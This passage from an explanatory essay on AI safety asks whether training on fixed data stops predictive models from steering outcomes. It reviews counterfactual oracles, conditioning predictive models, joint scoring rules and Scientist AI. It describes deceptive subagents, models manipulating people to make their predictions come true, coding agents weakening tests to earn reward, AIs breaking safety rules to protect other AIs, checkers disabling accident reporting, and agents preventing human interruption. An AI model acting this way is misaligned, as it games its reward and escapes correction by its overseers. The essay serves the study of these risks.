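They also argue that training would gradually remove a deceptive subagent. During training, the subagent would contribute only by approving the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating, and "a rock could do that". Gradient descent should therefore replace it with something simpler or put its weights to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, partly because the subagent and the imitating part might share weights. Another difficulty is that if the subagent always approves, some of its weights might not affect the loss, so it could last until the end of training, just as a habit that never shows up in the training data could.

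### What the archive leaves open

A predictor that steers in use can have exactly the same training loss as one that doesn't. The petrol forecasts show how. Suppose an archive covers only months when nobody published a forecast, and petrol ran short in 30% of them. Three predictors all give 0.3 for these months, but follow different rules once drivers read their forecasts:

| Rule when drivers read the forecast | Loss on the archive | Published forecast | Loss in use |
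|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the forecast's influence | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Be accurate after drivers react | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Get the lowest loss | 0.21 | 1 | 0.20 |

Only the predictor that seeks the lowest loss steers. No amount of data from the same kind of month, whether used for training or held out for testing, would distinguish it from the others. The data *underspecify* the predictor, meaning that several models fit the data but behave differently elsewhere.

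Adding other agencies' old forecasts to the data could let the predictor learn how drivers react to each forecast. But that knowledge is compatible with all three rules, so it wouldn't determine which forecast the predictor should publish.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that oracles judged on accuracy have an incentive to make the world more predictable, and that attempts to do so could be very dangerous even without self-fulfilling prophecies. Training on the petrol archive doesn't create that incentive, but it doesn't rule out a predictor that behaves as if it had one. Which predictor emerges depends on the network's design and the kinds of solution gradient descent tends to find, so the dispute about simplicity matters even when the loss is the same.

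Simplicity is one reason to expect predictors that don't steer. A predictor that ignores its influence can use a single rule everywhere, while one that steers needs an additional rule that never helped it in training. But a very capable model might already represent people who manipulate others to get what they want, and applying that knowledge to itself could be a smaller step than learning to steer from scratch. Only experiments on trained models can show how they generalise.

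### Has anyone run the experiment?

In 2019 Byrnes asked whether transformer language models produce manipulative predictions in interactive environments, and under exactly what conditions. He suggested that readers run experiments to find out. No test of exactly this kind appears to have been published.

Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment came closest to testing this in late 2022. They asked language models to choose at random between two options, A and B, one a helpful greeting and the other a string of insults and conspiracy theories. They recorded only the probabilities of the two letters. They reasoned that, because the letters are neutral, a model that avoided the letter for the toxic option must be anticipating the text that would follow.

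Across 1,088 prompts, the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference between a harmless option and a toxic one. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had tuned using human demonstrations and ratings, clearly favoured the harmless option. When both options were harmless or both were toxic, none of the tuned models showed much preference for either letter.

Murphy and Kinniment later realised that the result didn't prove lookahead. A tuned model might avoid the letter A just because it had appeared next to offensive text in the prompt. They planned a follow-up to distinguish these explanations, in which some prompts would imply that the model had to repeat the whole option and others would require only the letter. The experiment also concerned toxic text rather than predictable text, so the original models' lack of preference is only weak evidence about steering.

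Murphy and Kinniment also sketched a test closer to the all-zeros worry. Suppose a training set contains the word "this" 10,000 times. An ordinary English sentence follows it 9,999 times, and a strange symbol followed by a long run of the letter "a" follows it once. After "this", an accurate predictor should give the symbol a probability of about one in 10,000, while a model that favoured easy text would give it more. Choosing the symbol adds 13.3 bits of loss, but if ordinary text averages 3 bits per word, the run of "a"s makes up for that within five words. They said they would be surprised if GPT-3 failed such a test.

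The test would need a control, because models often misjudge the probability of rare events. Researchers could add a second symbol that is just as rare but comes before random characters. If the model assigned both symbols the same inflated probability, it would be bad at estimating rare events. If it consistently assigned a higher probability to the symbol that comes before the "a"s, it would be favouring predictable text.

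To answer Byrnes's question, researchers would also have to let the model's answer determine what it reads next. They could tell the model that it will receive articles about whichever material it names, and compare its answers with those it gives when told the next article is already fixed. If it names the material with clearer articles more often when it can choose, that would suggest steering. But the model might only be imitating people, who also prefer clear articles, so the researchers would need a case where the text easiest for the model to predict is not the text people would choose.

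## What does the argument contribute to safety?

An oracle is useful only if people read its answers, but reading them may lead people to change the events it predicts. The fixed-data argument suggests limiting this danger by ensuring that nothing rewards the oracle for its influence. Researchers have designed several kinds of predictor around that idea, each with a drawback such as less training data or lower accuracy.

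### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst about their counterfactual oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, plans for the highest reward, and can find some answer that would persuade people to release it. They make it safe by separating the answers that people read from the answers that earn a reward:

1. The oracle answers a question, and with some small probability the program hides the answer.
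2. If the program doesn't hide the answer, it shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
3. If the program hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle therefore gets no reward for an answer that influences people, and it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Training on fixed data protects against rewarding a predictor for steering, but this design would work even for an oracle that already plans ahead, as long as the oracle cares only about its reward for the current question and can't manipulate the automatic system.

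The drawback of a counterfactual oracle is that its published answers are wrong whenever reading them changes the outcome. If nobody reads the petrol forecast, the probability of a shortage is 30%, so the oracle forecasts 30%. Publishing that forecast raises the probability to 45%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same effect when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Ordinary retraining on published forecasts would settle on a forecast of 10.5 for this company, which is accurate only because publishing it raises the profit to 10.5.

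A warning is useful when it predicts the counterfactual, meaning what would happen if no one acted on the warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them.

Training is also slow, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the program hides 1% of them, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. Someone also has to make each hidden answer checkable. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors must test the treatment even when they can't see the oracle's answer. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world influenced by the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the hiding happens only inside the model of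 the world that the system uses for planning. No real answers would need hiding, but the design would depend on that model correctly predicting what happens when nobody reads the answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This limits the damage an answer can do, but it doesn't remove the incentive to influence outcomes. An oracle rewarded for naming the stock that will rise most can still name one that will rise because investors hear the prediction.

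### Asking for predictions instead of plans

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose getting useful work from a language model by describing a situation and having the model predict the text that would appear in it. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote an introduction saying that a full solution would follow. The new title changed which document the model was predicting but didn't give it any more knowledge about alignment.

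Their proposal assumes that the model makes each output its best prediction and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. Training on stored text doesn't guarantee this, because predictors that steer and predictors that don't can have the same training loss, as in the petrol example. Hubinger and colleagues think the risk is greater when people feed a model's output back to it as the next step of a longer task, because an early answer can then make a later one easier to predict. Splitting the task into parts that the model handles separately would avoid this.

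They still think a pure predictor is easier to obtain than most other safe systems, because its goal is simple. A model that already understands the world needs little added complexity to aim at predicting the next word, but much more to aim at satisfying human preferences. A deceptive model could therefore save much less complexity by replacing the prediction goal with a simpler one of its own.

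However, the predictor also needs a rule for which data it is predicting, such as the text on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. A deceptive model could do without a built-in rule and work out which predictions would best serve its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues think the likelihood of deception depends largely on how complex this rule is compared with whatever the deceptive model needs to track its goal. Nobody has measured either complexity in a large model.

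A model whose only goal is to make its current prediction accurate could still choose a self-fulfilling one. Hubinger and colleagues warn that such a model might favour very stable outcomes, and note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. One remedy is to have the model predict a world in which nobody reads its answers. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange has happened in that world, such as a takeover by a hostile AI. Asking only about the past avoids this problem but limits which questions people can ask.

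Even if everyone ignores one model's answers, other AI systems might predict what it would have answered and act on that. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think people would probably have to ask the model about worlds that contain no powerful AI.

### Harm without steering

A predictor that never steers can still write something dangerous, because it may accurately predict a dangerous author. Suppose someone asks for a research paper so advanced that there is a one-in-a-million chance that people wrote it and a one-in-100,000 chance that a hostile AI did. If the prompt makes the model treat the paper as real, the hostile AI is ten times as likely as people to be the author. An accurate predictor will then usually produce what the hostile AI would have written, including any hidden flaws or manipulation.

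Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking only for work that people could plausibly have done. They also advise against asking for anything more advanced than the model can produce, since this makes the model more likely to predict an AI author and doesn't improve the result.

A model may write a manipulative sentence to steer toward more predictable inputs or to imitate a manipulative person. Making its later inputs independent of what it writes should stop the steering but not the imitation. Using a dataset fixed in advance therefore doesn't prevent harmful imitation, since the dataset can still include lies and manipulation.

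Imitation may already explain some strange behaviour. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses AI systems that break safety rules to protect other AIs, even though this doesn't help with the user's task. It suggests that such systems may have picked up human drives by learning to continue human writing. This is a hypothesis, and reinforcement learning after pretraining could also have contributed.

### Making predictors compete

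Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* concerns a predictor that advises someone on a decision. In one example, a hospital has to decide whether to give a type of patient extra care, which would reduce their mortality from 90% to 20%. The hospital asks the predictor for a mortality forecast under each option, chooses the option with the lower forecast, and scores only that forecast, since it never learns what would have happened under the other option.

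If the forecaster is honest, the hospital gives extra care and the forecaster's average loss is 0.72 bits. If it instead claims that 95% of patients would die with extra care, the hospital withholds the care. Nobody can then test that false claim, and the forecaster's accurate forecast that 90% will die without extra care has an average loss of only 0.47 bits. The forecaster has lowered its loss by 0.25 bits by steering the hospital towards the deadlier but more predictable option.

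Hudson removes this incentive by making two forecasters compete. Each one's score is the other's loss minus its own, so the scores always add up to zero. For each option, the hospital goes by the more favourable of the two forecasts:

| Predicted deaths with extra care | Hospital's choice | First forecaster's score | Second forecaster's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forecast 20% | Extra care | 0 | 0 |
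| First 95%, second 20% | Extra care | −2.75 | 2.75 |
| Both forecast 95% | No extra care | 0 | 0 |

A more predictable outcome reduces both forecasters' losses, so neither gains an advantage from it. Context swapping works similarly by making a learner's influence help its competitors. If both forecasters give the false forecast, either can gain 2.75 bits by switching to the true one. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, no other kind can guarantee this whatever the decision-maker prefers. The protection is therefore unlikely to arise unless developers build it in.

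The proofs assume that the forecasters know the same things, which is easier to arrange with two copies of a model than with independent experts. The decision-maker also has to describe the options in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A forecast that the diner won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap, which could make the forecast come true.

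Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately included the predictor's influence on the decision in the gradient. Without competition, the predictors became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results continued to improve.

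A second experiment tested what happens when developers stop rewarding a predictor that has already learned to steer. Removing the influence from the gradient, as in training on historical data, reduced the steering. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced it faster and further. This is a toy result, but it suggests that learned steering could persist for some time after the reward for it ends.

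### A predictor with no stake in what happens

The most ambitious design is Scientist AI, a plan for a very capable predictor that isn't an agent. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals of its own and few ways of affecting the world. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues developed a theory of how to train it.

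The argument requires that the dataset be fixed and that no part of training depend on what a predictor's answers later cause. The second requirement also applies to choosing between saved versions of the model, so it rules out an outer loop that rewards influence.

Their formal version of this condition, *consequence-invariance*, involves relabelling future outcomes. If someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, swapping "heads" and "tails" changes neither the past nor the probabilities, so training should treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. A rule that rewarded predictors for bringing about heads would violate the condition. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify by observing a model's behaviour, and they leave open exactly how it relates to the plain ban on learning from consequences.

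Their design deals with imitation separately. Before training, a program rewrites ordinary text as a record of who claimed what. For example, "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society published this claim in 2025. To explain the record, the predictor has to estimate both whether the claim is true and why someone would make it. Users can then ask how likely a claim is to be true, rather than what a person would write.

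The predictor also estimates what would happen if the system released a particular forecast, and separate code selects which forecast to release. In the earlier bank example, the code could select the 10% forecast over the other two accurate ones because a bank run does harm. People can inspect the rule the code uses to select a forecast, whereas ordinary retraining has no such rule.

Bengio and colleagues also give a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

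P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible predictors with the same loss, where each predictor is weighted by how likely it is to occur before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

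Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. If a predictor had to fail 20 safety checks to cause harm, and a random predictor had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing each, only one predictor in 10²⁰ would fail them all. But the mistakes might not be independent, because a single hidden goal could cause all 20. They reply that training doesn't directly reward such a goal, so it should have little tendency to favour predictors that have one. That is plausible, but the theorem assumes that C is small rather than proving it. The bound therefore doesn't settle whether the simplest accurate predictor would contain a planner.

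The paper reports no experiments. It sets requirements for the program that rewrites the text but doesn't provide such a program. The design also requires training the predictor from scratch, so developers couldn't simply convert an existing language model, although the paper suggests fine-tuning one to test the approach.

Another limitation is that the dataset is fixed only within each training run. Later runs may include records of what earlier predictors' answers caused. This doesn't reward any predictor for steering, but successive predictors could still drift towards forecasts that help make themselves true.

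### The predictor inside an agent

By 2021, Byrnes wanted to apply the argument only to one component of a larger agent, not to a complete oracle. This component, the *world-model*, learns from prediction errors and predicts what would follow from a plan. A value function, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates how good the result would be, and a planner chooses what to do.

Byrnes was mildly optimistic that developers could prevent such a world-model from manipulating people to improve its predictions. But he called this an "infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole agent is safe, and expected the agent to be dangerously misaligned by default. A more accurate world-model would make this agent more dangerous, because a planner with bad goals could use the model's predictions to choose a lie that a customer would believe.

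The planner's actions determine what the agent observes next, and therefore what the world-model learns from. But updates from prediction errors don't reward the world-model for receiving observations that are easier to predict.

The value function has less protection. It estimates how well things will go, the agent acts on that estimate, and training later corrects the estimate using what happened. The estimate can therefore influence the result used to correct it, which can't happen when a model predicts the next word of a stored text.

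Byrnes changed his focus because he came to think that prediction alone probably wouldn't produce AGI. He bases much of his thinking on the brain. He believes that prediction errors train the brain areas that model sensory input, while reinforcement learning trains decisions. Inventing something takes many decisions, such as which idea to pursue and when to abandon it. Published papers show few of these decisions, so a model that learns only to predict papers gets little practice at making them.

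Hubinger and colleagues are more optimistic about what prediction can do. To predict what a group of researchers will have written a year from now, a model would have to work out much of what they would discover. Writing out its reasoning in steps would give it more computation for this. But they aim only for slightly superhuman performance on individual tasks, because requests for more than any group of people could achieve would make the model too likely to predict text written by an AI.

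Bengio and colleagues propose that a separate program could supply any agency that creative work requires, by querying the predictor and submitting its own plans to safety checks. They admit that the combined system may be an agent even though the predictor isn't, and their safety guarantee doesn't cover such systems. So their proposal doesn't really counter Byrnes's conclusion that a highly capable system would contain some agency. But they propose to put that agency in code that people can inspect, whereas much of the agency in Byrnes's system would be in learned components.

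Under this arrangement, a predictor could check an agent's actions. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and independent verification and operational controls would provide further protection.

A checker of this kind is safer if it isn't rewarded for what happens after its approvals. If developers rewarded it whenever few accident reports followed, it could earn the reward by approving patches that disable the reporting system. A predictor trained only on fixed records of past patches would have no such reward, although it could still be wrong about new patches.

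### How the systems of 2026 are trained

The most advanced AI systems of 2026 meet the conditions of the fixed-data argument only during pretraining on stored text. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that people prefer or that complete a task. Bengio and colleagues, who propose an alternative, argue that rewarding outputs for their effect on human evaluators adds to the pressure on models to steer the world instead of answering honestly.

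Another condition doesn't hold when a model uses tools, because a model that searches the web or runs code determines much of its own later input. A reward for finishing the task can then reinforce early actions that made later steps easier. For example, if developers reward a coding agent when a program passes its tests, the agent can earn the reward by fixing the program or, if nothing stops it, by weakening the tests. Weakening the tests is similar to replacing a difficult file with zeros, except that it makes the task easier rather than the data more predictable.

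Models also help produce their successors' training data. Fixing the dataset for each run doesn't undo that influence. It also doesn't prevent pre-release user tests from favouring a model because of how it affects people.

Current systems can please people and complete tasks without seeking predictable data, so none of this shows that they do seek it. But predictable surroundings can help an agent finish a task. If each of ten steps goes as planned 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 60% of the time. Raising each step's reliability to 99% increases that to about 90%. The agent might do this by tidying its files or by preventing people from interrupting its work. Training that rewards only the finished task would reinforce both behaviors.
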